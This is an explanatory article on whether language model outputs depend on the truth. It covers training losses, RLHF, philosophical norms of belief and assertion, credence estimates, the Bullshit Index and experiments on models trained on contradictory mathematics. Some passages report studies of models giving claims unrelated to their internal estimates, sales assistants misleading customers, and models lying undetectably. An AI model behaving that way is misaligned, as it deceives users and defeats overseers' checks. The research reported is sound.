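# Sensitivity of language model outputs to truth and correctness norms

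## How language models are trained and what makes a text correct

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such programs, which use these probabilities to produce each answer one small piece of text at a time. The probabilities come from a neural network that developers train on an enormous collection of writing, called the corpus. The people who wrote it were sometimes right, sometimes mistaken and sometimes making things up on purpose.

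This raises the empirical question of whether what a model writes depends on what is true, so that it would have written something different if the facts had been different. It also raises the philosophical question of whether a model that writes something false has fallen short of a standard that applies to it, as a person with a false belief has, or has only let down its reader. Both questions are hard to discuss without knowing what the training rewards.

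### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens roughly match words. Text in other languages takes more tokens per word. For example, the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a twelve-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

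Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", treat each city as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these probabilities for the last word (the numbers are invented): Sydney 0.55, Canberra 0.35, Melbourne 0.06, everything else 0.04. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, compares such predictions with the word that actually came next in the corpus. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word:

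loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

If the passage in the corpus ends with "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.35, or about 1.05. If the writer mistakenly wrote "Sydney", the loss is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. Training averages this loss over a vast number of positions and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to lower the average. The loss is usually called cross-entropy loss because it compares the predicted distribution with a "correct" one in which the actual next token has probability 1 and every other token has 0. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the correct answer, in this technical sense, is simply the next word in the corpus.

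Suppose a corpus of careless travel blogs contains the words "The capital of Australia is" 100 times, followed by "Sydney" 60 times and "Canberra" 40 times, in contexts that offer no clue to the writer's reliability. The lowest possible average loss on that next word is about 0.67, and the model that achieves it gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.4. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 would almost always be right about Australia, but its average loss would be about 2.77. In real corpora, "Canberra" follows these words more often than in this example, and the context usually does contain clues. But when writers get a sentence wrong more often than right, in contexts the model cannot tell apart, the model with the lowest average loss gives wrong continuations more total probability than the right one.

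The random draw does not favour true tokens either. Developers often adjust it with a setting called temperature, and a low temperature shifts probability towards the tokens that are already most likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the half-trained model above would choose Sydney about 70% of the time instead of 55%, which makes its output more predictable and, in this case, more often false.

A model can also avoid falsehood completely and still do badly on the training loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model whose only output is "I don't know" makes no errors but fails to match the distribution of text, which is what the loss rewards. They also prove that even with an error-free corpus, a well-fitted model would produce some falsehoods, chiefly about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. Actual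 corpora also contain mistakes, which models may copy. Uneven coverage makes the problem worse, and *PretrainRL* (2026) treats imbalance in how often different facts appear as a primary cause of false output.

### From base model to chat model

A base model is a language model that has been pre-trained but not trained any further. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, one early GPT model produced a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, since one exercise in a list tends to follow another, but it is useless as an answer.

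A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further so that it answers its users. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which everything both models write is true, but only the chat model's text reads as a reply. Both models receive the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The chat model, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

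Fine-tuning is any training that follows pre-training. In its simplest form, instruction tuning, the model is given requests paired with suitable responses and learns to predict each response, token by token, from the request. The loss is still cross-entropy, now computed on the response alone, but the model has different text to match. Training pulls the model towards right answers if the people who wrote the responses took care to get things right, but if one of them wrote "Sydney", it still pulls the model towards "Sydney", as it did in pre-training.

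Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces the fixed text with a judgment. The classic recipe is that of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers for ordinary fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same request. From these rankings the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, by minimising

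−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result, σ of the difference in scores, serves as an estimate of the probability that a rater would choose the first answer over the second. In the last step they adjusted the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

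This procedure fits the preferences of particular people working under particular instructions. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Jurafsky and Martin adapt an example from a public preference dataset in which the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes". The preferred answer starts with an admission of ignorance, followed by the claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

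Training has changed since 2022. Much of the feedback now comes from other AI models, as Lambert notes, and developers have shifted effort towards rewards that a program can check, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. In that example, an answer earns the reward because it is correct, but some checkable rewards don't depend on correctness. Jurafsky and Martin cite a training prompt on whether the moon landing was government propaganda, where the response must contain "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe". The check is only for the wording, so any of the three passes.

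Finally, prompting changes no weights, so its effect lasts only until the conversation ends. A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model, and it alters the output because every probability depends on the preceding text. Putting "Q:" before a question and "A:" after it makes even a base model likely to continue with an answer, because lists of questions and answers are common on the web. Worked examples in the prompt also help, though apparently more by showing the task and the format than by supplying facts, since Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve performance.

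### Four senses of "correct"

These procedures reward different things, and people use "correct" for all of them. An output may be likely given the corpus, true, faithful to a document the user supplied, or approved by a rater.

Suppose a base model has learned from the travel blogs. Asked for the capital of Australia without further context, it will most probably produce "Sydney", which is the likely answer but a false one, since the capital is Canberra. Suppose a user then pastes in a page from a 1925 guidebook, whose author calls Melbourne the capital because the federal parliament was sitting there, and asks which city the page gives. The faithful answer is "Melbourne". A hurried rater who skips the page, knows where the capital is and likes a full reply might prefer "Canberra, home of the federal parliament since 1901". That answer is unfaithful to the page and also gets the date wrong,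 since parliament moved to Canberra in 1927. A better answer could report what the guidebook's author wrote and add that the capital today is Canberra. It would be faithful and true, and would probably please the rater too. These senses of correctness can therefore agree, but nothing in the training guarantees that they will.

Researchers should measure rater preference, faithfulness to a source and truth separately. Ouyang and colleagues used rater preference as their main measure. For faithfulness, they counted how often a model made up information in tasks such as summarising, where everything should come from the supplied text. The rate was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. For truth, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. The preference and truthfulness results sometimes differed. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model,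 with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, yet the small model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of equal size. The two measurements used different questions, so they do not prove that training for approval made the model less accurate, but they do show that one score cannot substitute for the other.

The word "hallucination", which researchers use for plausible falsehoods, blurs the same distinctions. Kalai and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. The extrinsic category combines two standards that differ wherever the training data is wrong. This causes no problem in their proofs, because they assume the training data contains no errors, so every falsehood also departs from the data.

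Honesty differs from truthfulness because it depends on whether a speaker believes what they assert. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty because they had no way to infer a model's beliefs. Their choice leaves open whether a model has beliefs.

### Believing, imagining and asserting

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) uses the concept of a standard of correctness, which is what a state must achieve in order not to be defective. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief gives them useful confidence in the kitchen, while someone who only imagines it has not. Both states represent the same situation, but falsity alone is a defect only in the belief.

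Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, make a similar distinction. They argue that believing, assuming and imagining something all involve regarding it as true, but that thinking of an attitude as a belief also means holding it to the standard of being correct if and only if it is true. This idea is often expressed as "belief aims at truth", a phrase the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* traces to Bernard Williams in 1973. Philosophers still disagree about whether the aim is truth itself or something else, such as knowledge or justification. Sinhababu, in *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination*, uses counterexamples to argue that applying a norm of truth is neither necessary nor sufficient to separate believing from imagining, and that differences in how the states function are enough. If that is right, whether a language model has beliefs depends on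 what its internal states do, and the absence of a standard of truth would not settle the question.

Similar rules exist for speech. The truth norm says that one should assert only what is true, and its counterpart for belief is that one should believe only what is true. Under the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defended in 1996 and 2000 and which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes, one must assert something only if one knows it. The two norms of assertion differ on lucky guesses. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. If one of those guesses had been right, it would have met the truth norm but broken the knowledge norm, assuming either norm applies to a language model.

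The pre-training loss gives little support to that supposition. Its formula contains a probability and the next token of the corpus, but no term for truth. Hofweber and colleagues infer that the internal states of a base model are supposed only to help predict text. They argue that this holds even if the network has built a representation of the world to predict better, because a simplified and false representation that served prediction well would still be doing what it was supposed to do. They also think that fine-tuning for truthfulness can give some models a standard of truth, but that is a separate and contested argument.

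The formula does not show that a model only predicts tokens, or that its output therefore cannot depend on the facts. Drawing that conclusion is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". It overlooks the later stages of training, which have other objectives, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. A network trained only to predict text may learn to translate or to solve mathematical problems, although neither task appears in the loss. Truth does not appear there either, and researchers have to test trained models to find out whether their statements nevertheless vary with the facts.

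## What it means for a model's output to be sensitive to truth

An answer can be true, depend on the facts or match the model's own estimate, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, a model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia is correct, but it might have given that answer whatever the capital was. It might also have given it even though its token probabilities, measured another way, were higher for Sydney.

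### Accuracy, truth-sensitivity and agreement

Accuracy is the share of a model's statements that are true, regardless of why they are true. It depends on the questions as well as the model. A program that always answers "yes" scores 50% on a list of questions where "yes" is right half the time, and 90% on one where it is right nine times in ten.

Truth-sensitivity is the degree to which a model's output would change if the facts, or the model's evidence about them, were different. Correct answers alone cannot establish it, because they don't show what the model would have written if the facts or evidence had been different.

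A model's claims agree with its internal estimates if it affirms the statements it rates as probable and denies those it rates as improbable. An internal estimate is the probability that a statement is true, which researchers can read from the model's token probabilities or its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). Agreement doesn't depend on the facts, so a badly misinformed model can have perfect agreement.

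Of the three, truth-sensitivity most needs an exact definition, and Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge supplies one. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, gives Nozick's four conditions for a person S to know a proposition p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

Condition 3 is called variance and condition 4 is called adherence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on reliabilism gives an example of a belief that fails each. Smith correctly believes that the cat is on the mat, but only because of some tea leaves. Smith would have believed it even if the cat had been elsewhere, so the belief fails variance. Jones believes it is Friday whenever Johnson wears a green shirt. If Johnson had worn a red shirt this Friday, Jones would not have believed it was Friday, so the belief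 fails adherence.

Nozick explained both conditions in terms of possible worlds, or ways things could have been. Variance concerns the closest worlds in which p is false, meaning those that differ least from reality. Adherence concerns nearby worlds in which p is still true but other details differ.

Nozick then had to amend the conditions to handle a case in which a grandmother sees her grandson running around and believes he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe it. Yet she seems to know that he is well. Nozick solved this by holding the method fixed. If the boy were ill and she used the same method, looking at him, she would not believe that he was well.

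These conditions can be applied to a language model if output takes the place of belief. A model tracks p if, answering by the same method, it would not assert p if p were false and would assert p if p were true. The conditions either hold or fail for a single proposition, so researchers measure the degree of sensitivity by counting how often they hold across many propositions, or many variations of one. There is no possible world in which 7 is not prime, so tests on mathematics have to vary the question or the evidence instead of the truth of the proposition.

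Tracking a fact in this sense is not enough for knowledge. Barrington describes a patient who trusts an accurate medical test despite overwhelming evidence against it, evidence that is misleading by an extraordinary coincidence. The patient's belief tracks the disease, but Barrington denies that it is knowledge because the patient had every reason to distrust the test. Finding that a model tracks a fact therefore does not show that the model knows it, or that it believes anything at all.

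### Four test cases

| Case | Accuracy | Truth-sensitivity | Agreement with an internal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock | Right twice a day | None | No estimate to agree with |
| Printed dictionary | High when new | Present until printing, none afterwards | No estimate to agree with |
| Well-informed liar | Very low | High, but in reverse | Systematic disagreement |
| Model asked about a fact that changed after training | Wrong about that fact | None to the change | Can be perfect |

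Suppose someone looks at a clock that stopped at three, and it happens to be three o'clock. The teaching site Philosophy A Level uses this case to show how a belief can be justified but true only by luck. The clock fails variance, because it would still show three at ten past. It passes adherence, because it shows three whenever it is three. A model that only outputs "I don't know" passes variance, because it never asserts p when p is false, but it fails adherence, because it doesn't assert p when p is true either. This is why tracking requires both conditions.

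The dictionary is sensitive to what words mean while its editors are at work, because they would have written a different entry if a word had meant something else. Once the book is printed, the entry stays the same even if the word's meaning changes. Hofweber and colleagues use the dictionary to make another point, that people can learn about the world from an object that has no knowledge. They also give the example of animal tracks in snow. Nobody thinks the snow has beliefs, but the tracks are highly sensitive to the facts, since they would not be there if no animal had crossed.

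A well-informed, consistent liar fails both of Nozick's conditions, because the liar asserts p exactly when p is false. But the liar's statements depend on the facts as closely as an honest person's do, and a listener who knew about the habit could recover the truth by negating each statement. Truth-sensitivity as defined above includes both kinds of dependence, while tracking requires the statements to match the facts.

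A prompt can make a model behave much like a liar whose false answers still depend on the facts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a 2026 paper, tests Google's Gemma 3 27B in a context called "opposite day", after the game in which people say the reverse of what they mean. On general factual questions, the model's accuracy was 99.0% with no preceding text and 11.8% on opposite day. Guessing between a true and a false answer would give about 50%, so most of the answers still depended on the facts. The reversal was weaker on questions about the model's own identity, where accuracy fell to 26.7%, and on questions about consciousness, where it fell only to 45.5%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

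Suppose Australia moved its capital to Melbourne next month. A model whose training had already ended would still answer "Canberra", and if its internal estimate for Canberra was 0.98, that estimate would stay at 0.98. The model would be less accurate by one fact even though nothing in it had changed, and its answer would agree with its internal estimate as much as before.

### From the world to the text to the model

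The old answer did depend on the facts, though, unlike the reading of a stopped clock. When parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, people saw and recorded the move. Later writers copied and corrected those records, developers collected some of the resulting text, and training adjusted a network's weights to predict it. If parliament had settled at Dalgety, the site it chose in 1904 and gave up in 1908, the texts would name Dalgety, and the model very probably would too.

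Whether "Canberra" meets the variance condition therefore depends on what counts as the same method. Barrington treats this as a general difficulty for Nozick. The grandmother's method might be "eyesight", "looking at Grandson" or "watching Grandson zip around". The narrowest description makes the test useless, because she could then use the same method in the world where he is ill only if he were zipping around there too. Similarly, if a model's method is "these weights with this prompt", its probabilities are the same whatever happened in Australia, so no answer could be sensitive. If the method is "train on what people wrote, then answer", many answers can be sensitive.

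Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes two ways an output can be answerable to the facts. An output has derivative answerability if it inherits the effects of corrections that people made against the facts before or during training. It has live answerability if a new discrepancy between the output and the world can still affect what the system produces. When a model with no access to anything outside its prompt names the capital of Australia, its answer has at most derivative answerability. If the capital moved to Melbourne after training, the inherited corrections would no longer be enough to make that answer correct.

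A model can also fail to inherit sensitivity to truth because its training text lacks it. Reynolds points out that dense propaganda leaves traces in a corpus as persistent as those of a scientific literature. A model trained on propaganda inherits a practice in which people corrected one another for departing from the party line, so its output depends on the text but not on the facts the text describes. In another of Reynolds's examples, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might come from a calibrated instrument or from a model that produces it because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence could be true in both cases, but only the instrument's reading would have been different if the sample had contained 5 mg.

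Reynolds expects models that rely on text alone to do well where writing on a subject is plentiful and stable, and badly on recent events, local observations, fresh measurements and exact details such as quotations and author lists. A search tool should help most with facts that someone has written down. It retrieves documents and places them in the prompt, so current records can affect the answer. After a move to Melbourne, news pages would change within hours, and a model with search could answer correctly without any change to its weights.

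Retrieval can also fail. Reynolds lists an outdated search index, a document cut in the wrong place so that only half a record arrives, and a passage that resembles the question in wording but doesn't answer it. Even when retrieval works, the output depends on a page that may be wrong. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested models on turning structured data into sentences, where some of the data contradicted real facts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' faithfulness to the false data was only 0.049 points lower than to the true data. In this task, a conflict with what the models had learned in training did very little to keep false data out of their output. The task was to put the supplied data into words, however, so the result doesn't show that a model would repeat a false page when someone asks it for the facts.

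Reynolds separates access to evidence from corrective control, the capacity to detect and repair a new error. Corrective control also requires a check that doesn't just repeat the original mistake, a discrepancy specific enough to act on, and a revision that arrives in time. If a model gives a wrong date and the search tool returns a page generated by the same model, the page will probably confirm the error. In a chat without stored memory, even a good correction affects only the rest of that conversation.

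### Reading an estimate from token probabilities

Researchers can't change Australian history to test the variance condition, but they can change the evidence a model is given and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit*. A customer sees three products and their prices, and a model acting as sales assistant has a table of features hidden from the customer. The researchers varied whether the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or unspecified, and checked whether the assistant's claim changed with it. This measures truth-sensitivity with respect to the supplied evidence. Measuring agreement also requires a number for the model's internal estimate.

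Hofweber and colleagues define a number they call the model's credence in a proposition p by correcting two simpler versions. The simplest is the probability that the next token is "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?". This is too low, because a model can also assent with "yeah" or "indeed". They decided against forcing the model to choose between "yes" and "no" because this would alter the model or its prompt, and they wanted a definition that fits any model as it is. Instead, they add up the probabilities of all sequences that express assent and call the sum as(p). If the list of sequences contains both "yes" and "yes, indeed", the sum counts some of the probability twice.

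The sum is still too low, because some probability goes to replies that avoid the question, such as a statement that an AI model cannot discuss the subject. These reveal nothing about how strongly the model leans towards p. Hofweber and colleagues therefore also add up the probabilities of all sequences that express dissent, ds(p), and take the ratio:

credence in p = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model, asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, other forms of assent 0.10, "no" 0.12, other forms of dissent 0.03, and evasive replies the remaining 0.25 (the numbers are invented). The simplest version gives 0.50. The sum of assents gives 0.60. The full formula gives 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. The Yes-No approximation uses only "yes" and "no" and gives 0.50 / 0.62, or about 0.81.

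Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" when they calculate a model's credence in p. A model's expressions of certainty ought to match its credence, and nobody could check whether they do if the calculation already included them. For a similar reason, the definition does not require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat that as a requirement of rationality, which a model can violate. A base model trained on contradictory text, for example, might have a credence above 0.5 in both p and not-p.

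In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of dividing by assent plus dissent. They compared the probability of the answer "True" with the same probability divided by the total for "True" and "False", using 48,680 short statements in eight languages and 12 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters. The division lowered the average calibration error, the typical gap between the estimates and the share of statements that are actually true, from 0.339 to 0.206. It also raised the chance that a true statement gets a higher estimate than a false one from 0.59 to 0.69, where 0.5 would be guesswork. For models of this size, the corrected estimate is still a rough guide to the facts.

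Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that their formula captures only revealed belief and so fails for a model that can lie. If a model has learned to deny something that its internal states represent as true, the formula assigns that claim a low credence and does not detect the lie. Srey and colleagues also tested an estimate that does not rely on a yes or a no. It compares how probable a statement's wording is after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones. It separated true from false statements about as well as the yes-or-no estimate and had a lower average calibration error, at 0.115, although part of that gain came from estimates in Hindi and Thai that stayed close to the middle of the scale.

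### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index combines an estimate with a claim. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his description of the speaker's motive as "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are". A liar, by contrast, has to consider what is true in order to say something else.

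For each statement, the researchers need the model's internal estimate p, between 0 and 1, and its explicit claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". They obtain p by putting a multiple-choice question to the model and reading the probability of the first token of its answer. To obtain y in the shop experiment, they have a second language model read the assistant's reply to the customer and classify what it claims. The formula has only two values for a claim, so researchers must either drop a hedged reply or force it into one of them. The index is

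BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average estimate for the statements the model calls true, μ₀ is the average for those it calls false, σ is the standard deviation of all the estimates, and q is the share of statements the model calls true. The quantity r is the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables can only be 0 or 1. An index near 0 means that claims follow estimates closely, and one near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated.

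Suppose four statements have estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.354. If the model labels the first two true and the last two false, μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15 and q is 0.5. Then r = 0.70 / 0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.99, and the index is about 0.01. The index is slightly above 0 because the estimates vary within each group while the claims do not.

If the model also calls the last statement true, despite its estimate of 0.1, the average μ₁ falls to 0.6, μ₀ becomes 0.2 and q rises to 0.75. This gives r = 0.40 / 0.354 × 0.433, or about 0.49, and an index of about 0.51. This one claim moves the index halfway up the scale, so values from small samples mean little.

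If the model calls all four statements true, the index is undefined, because there is no μ₀ to calculate and q(1 − q) is 0. This is awkward, because calling everything true regardless of one's estimate is about the clearest case of indifference possible. In larger samples, a single denial is enough to define the index. With 50 statements at 0.9 and 50 at 0.1, a model that calls everything true except one of the improbable statements gets an index of about 0.90.

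A consistent liar gets the same index as an honest speaker. If the claims are false, false, true and true, r is about −0.99 and the index is again about 0.01. This fits Frankfurt's distinction, since a liar is not indifferent to the truth, but a low index does not show that a speaker is honest. Liang and colleagues therefore also check the sign of r, which is positive for sincere claims and negative for systematically inverted ones.

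Because the index uses a correlation, it also does not depend on the overall level of the estimates. If the estimates were 0.99, 0.98, 0.92 and 0.91 and the model's claims remained true, true, false and false, the index would still be about 0.01, although the model would be denying two statements that it rates as more than 90% probable.

The index also does not measure whether the model's statements are true. If the statements with estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 are false and the other two are true, a model that sincerely reports its estimates is wrong all four times and still gets 0.01. A model that lied about the same estimates would be right all four times. Liang and colleagues leave out accuracy intentionally, because they want to separate honest mistakes from disregard for what the model internally represents.

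These properties matter for interpreting published values, including those Liang and colleagues use to compare models before and after RLHF. One of their additional analyses included only scenarios in which the hidden information about a product was unfavourable. A well-informed model's estimates would hardly vary across these scenarios, so the correlation would mostly reflect noise, and a high index there is weak evidence of indifference. The table for that analysis is also inconsistent. It gives GPT-4o-mini a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but the formula gives an index of 0.52 for that correlation. Every correlation in the table is ten times the size implied by its index.

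The estimate p also comes from a question that the model answers. If training has taught a model to give customers pleasing replies without changing its multiple-choice answers, the index will show the difference. But if training has shifted both in the same direction, claims and estimates will still match and the index will stay low. This is one reason researchers also try to read estimates from a model's activations, without asking it anything.

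## Whether learning to predict text favours true statements

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting its corpus, whether or not the corpus is true. It could still favour true statements if they were easier to predict than false ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a reason in 2024 why they might be. He said that "all the true things are connected in the world", and that lies don't fit into the web that truths form.

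Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, finds two ideas in this remark, consistency and coherence. A set of statements is consistent if it contains no contradictions. It is coherent if the statements also support one another, so that someone who lost one could infer it from the rest. A list of unrelated truths is consistent but not coherent. An atlas is coherent because, for example, anyone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris.

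Coherence is the property that would help a model predict text. Suppose a corpus contains thousands of multiplications, half of them wrong. A single procedure produces all the right answers, so a model that learns it can also predict the right answers to new problems. If the wrong answers are careless slips, no procedure produces them, so the model must either memorise each one or spread its probability over many possible mistakes.

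But errors can also cohere. Queloz gives the example of a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. Their statements support one another, so the detective can tell that the story is false only when it conflicts with independently established facts. Queloz suggests that developers could give a model a similar check by giving authoritative sources extra weight in training. If they don't, the argument implies that a model will favour right answers over equally frequent errors when the errors are scattered, but not when they all follow one rule.

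### Training on contradictory mathematics

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested both predictions on small models trained from scratch. The main corpora each contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. Nothing in the text marked which solution was correct.

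One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In the random-error corpus, the incorrect solution contained an arbitrary slip that led, for instance, to 2x + 11. In the coherent-error corpus, incorrect solutions to problems of the same type all used the same false rule. For example, the rule that a(b + c) equals ab + c would give 2x + 5 for this problem.

The usual test of a preference is whether the model gives the right solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. This overstates the preference when there are many ways to be wrong. If half the solutions in the corpus were right, a model that only reproduced the corpus frequencies would give the right solution a probability of 50%. If it had not learned which error went with which problem, it might divide the other 50% among 12 possible errors, giving each about 4%. The right solution would then be far more probable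 than any single error, even though the model gave it no more probability than all the errors combined.

Krestnikov's corrected measure compares the right solution with every error that the program generating the corpus could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that reproduces the corpus frequencies scores exactly 50% when the right solution is compared with all possible errors together, however many there are. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to the right solution, 0.10 to the error that appeared in the corpus, and 0.30 to all other possible errors combined. If we count only the error from the corpus, the right solution's share is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%. If we count all the errors, its share is 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%, which means the model shows no preference for the right solution.

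The table gives results for four model sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the model rated the right solution above the one error in the corpus. The last column includes only problems whose right and wrong solutions are the same length.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, coherent errors | Share, coherent errors, equal length |
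|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Only the largest of these models favoured the truth over random errors, by 9 points. The margin was 37 points when measured by pair accuracy, which suggested a strong preference for the truth at every model size.

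The low shares of the smaller models do not mean that they preferred falsehoods, because a model that has not learned the mathematics gives some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in its corpus. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on a related corpus with no errors, where the ideal share is 100%. The largest model scored 99.7% and the smallest 64.1%, so a slight preference for correct answers in the small models could have gone undetected. On a second corpus, made with a different generator, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

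When the errors were coherent, the models showed no preference for the truth at any size. They favoured the true solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% mainly to length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter texts tend to receive more probability. The outcome depended on how common the coherent errors were. When they made up 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The same thing happened with the careless travel blogs that mostly named Sydney as Australia's capital.

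Scattered errors can reduce accuracy less than the shares suggest, because a model set to choose its most probable answer is correct whenever the right answer is more probable than any single error. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven errors have 0.1 each, the model answers correctly even though the errors total 0.7. Krestnikov had the models solve 500 test problems in this way. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8%, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. The random-error models also did better at the smaller sizes, where the share showed no preference, so scattering errors can make a model more accurate without making it favour the truth.

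### What makes an error easy to learn

Krestnikov first explained the preference as an effect of compression. Minimising the training loss is equivalent to finding a short code for the corpus, and one rule that gives all the right answers is shorter than a list of unrelated mistakes. If so, a false system with a longer description should lose more probability. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim because two experiments designed to support it failed under the corrected measure.

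In the first, each problem type had several false rules, and the generator chose one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The apparent preference for true answers arose because the probability of a false answer was split between two answers.

The second experiment used one false rule, which was to multiply two numbers and then add an amount from a table. The first number determined which entry to use, and adding entries made the rule longer to describe. In the 86-million-parameter models, lengthening the table from 1 entry to 64 raised the right answer's share against the single error in the corpus from 55.6% to 71.8%, but lowered its share against all possible errors from 55.6% to 51.3%.

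The one-entry table is also an exception to the main finding on coherent errors. It is a single consistent rule, yet the right answer's share was above 50% at every size. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

A third experiment pointed to predictability rather than length. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and varied how the false answer to each problem was chosen. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten amounts to add to the correct answer. If the digit 7 meant "add 3", for example, the false answer to 7 × 8 would be 59. Models could learn this rule and so predict the error. In other versions, the choice was random or followed a formula too complicated for the models to learn.

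On new problems, the share was between 54.5% and 56.8% with random selection and between 43.1% and 44.7% with the learnable selector. The formula that the models failed to learn also assigned a single error to each problem, but it gave results like those of random selection. The share depended on whether the model could predict the error, and a rule the model had not learned did not help it do so.

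Krestnikov does not conclude that the models had come to favour the false system, although a share below 50% suggests it. In the 474-million-parameter model, the right answer still had 65.1% of the probability compared only with the error that the selector picked. The overall share fell below half because the model also gave probability to other errors, and it may simply have been less sure of the right answer. The saved results are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

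These experiments support a limited version of Amodei's argument. Training can favour truths over errors that the model cannot predict, but the effect is modest and gives little protection against a consistent falsehood. The evidence comes from small models and formal mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which learn from text with many clues to a writer's reliability. Some researchers think models use such clues to infer a hidden variable for truthfulness. On altered Wikipedia paragraphs, where one substitution turned every "France" into "Japan", Krestnikov's models again failed to favour the original text.

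### Facts that follow no pattern

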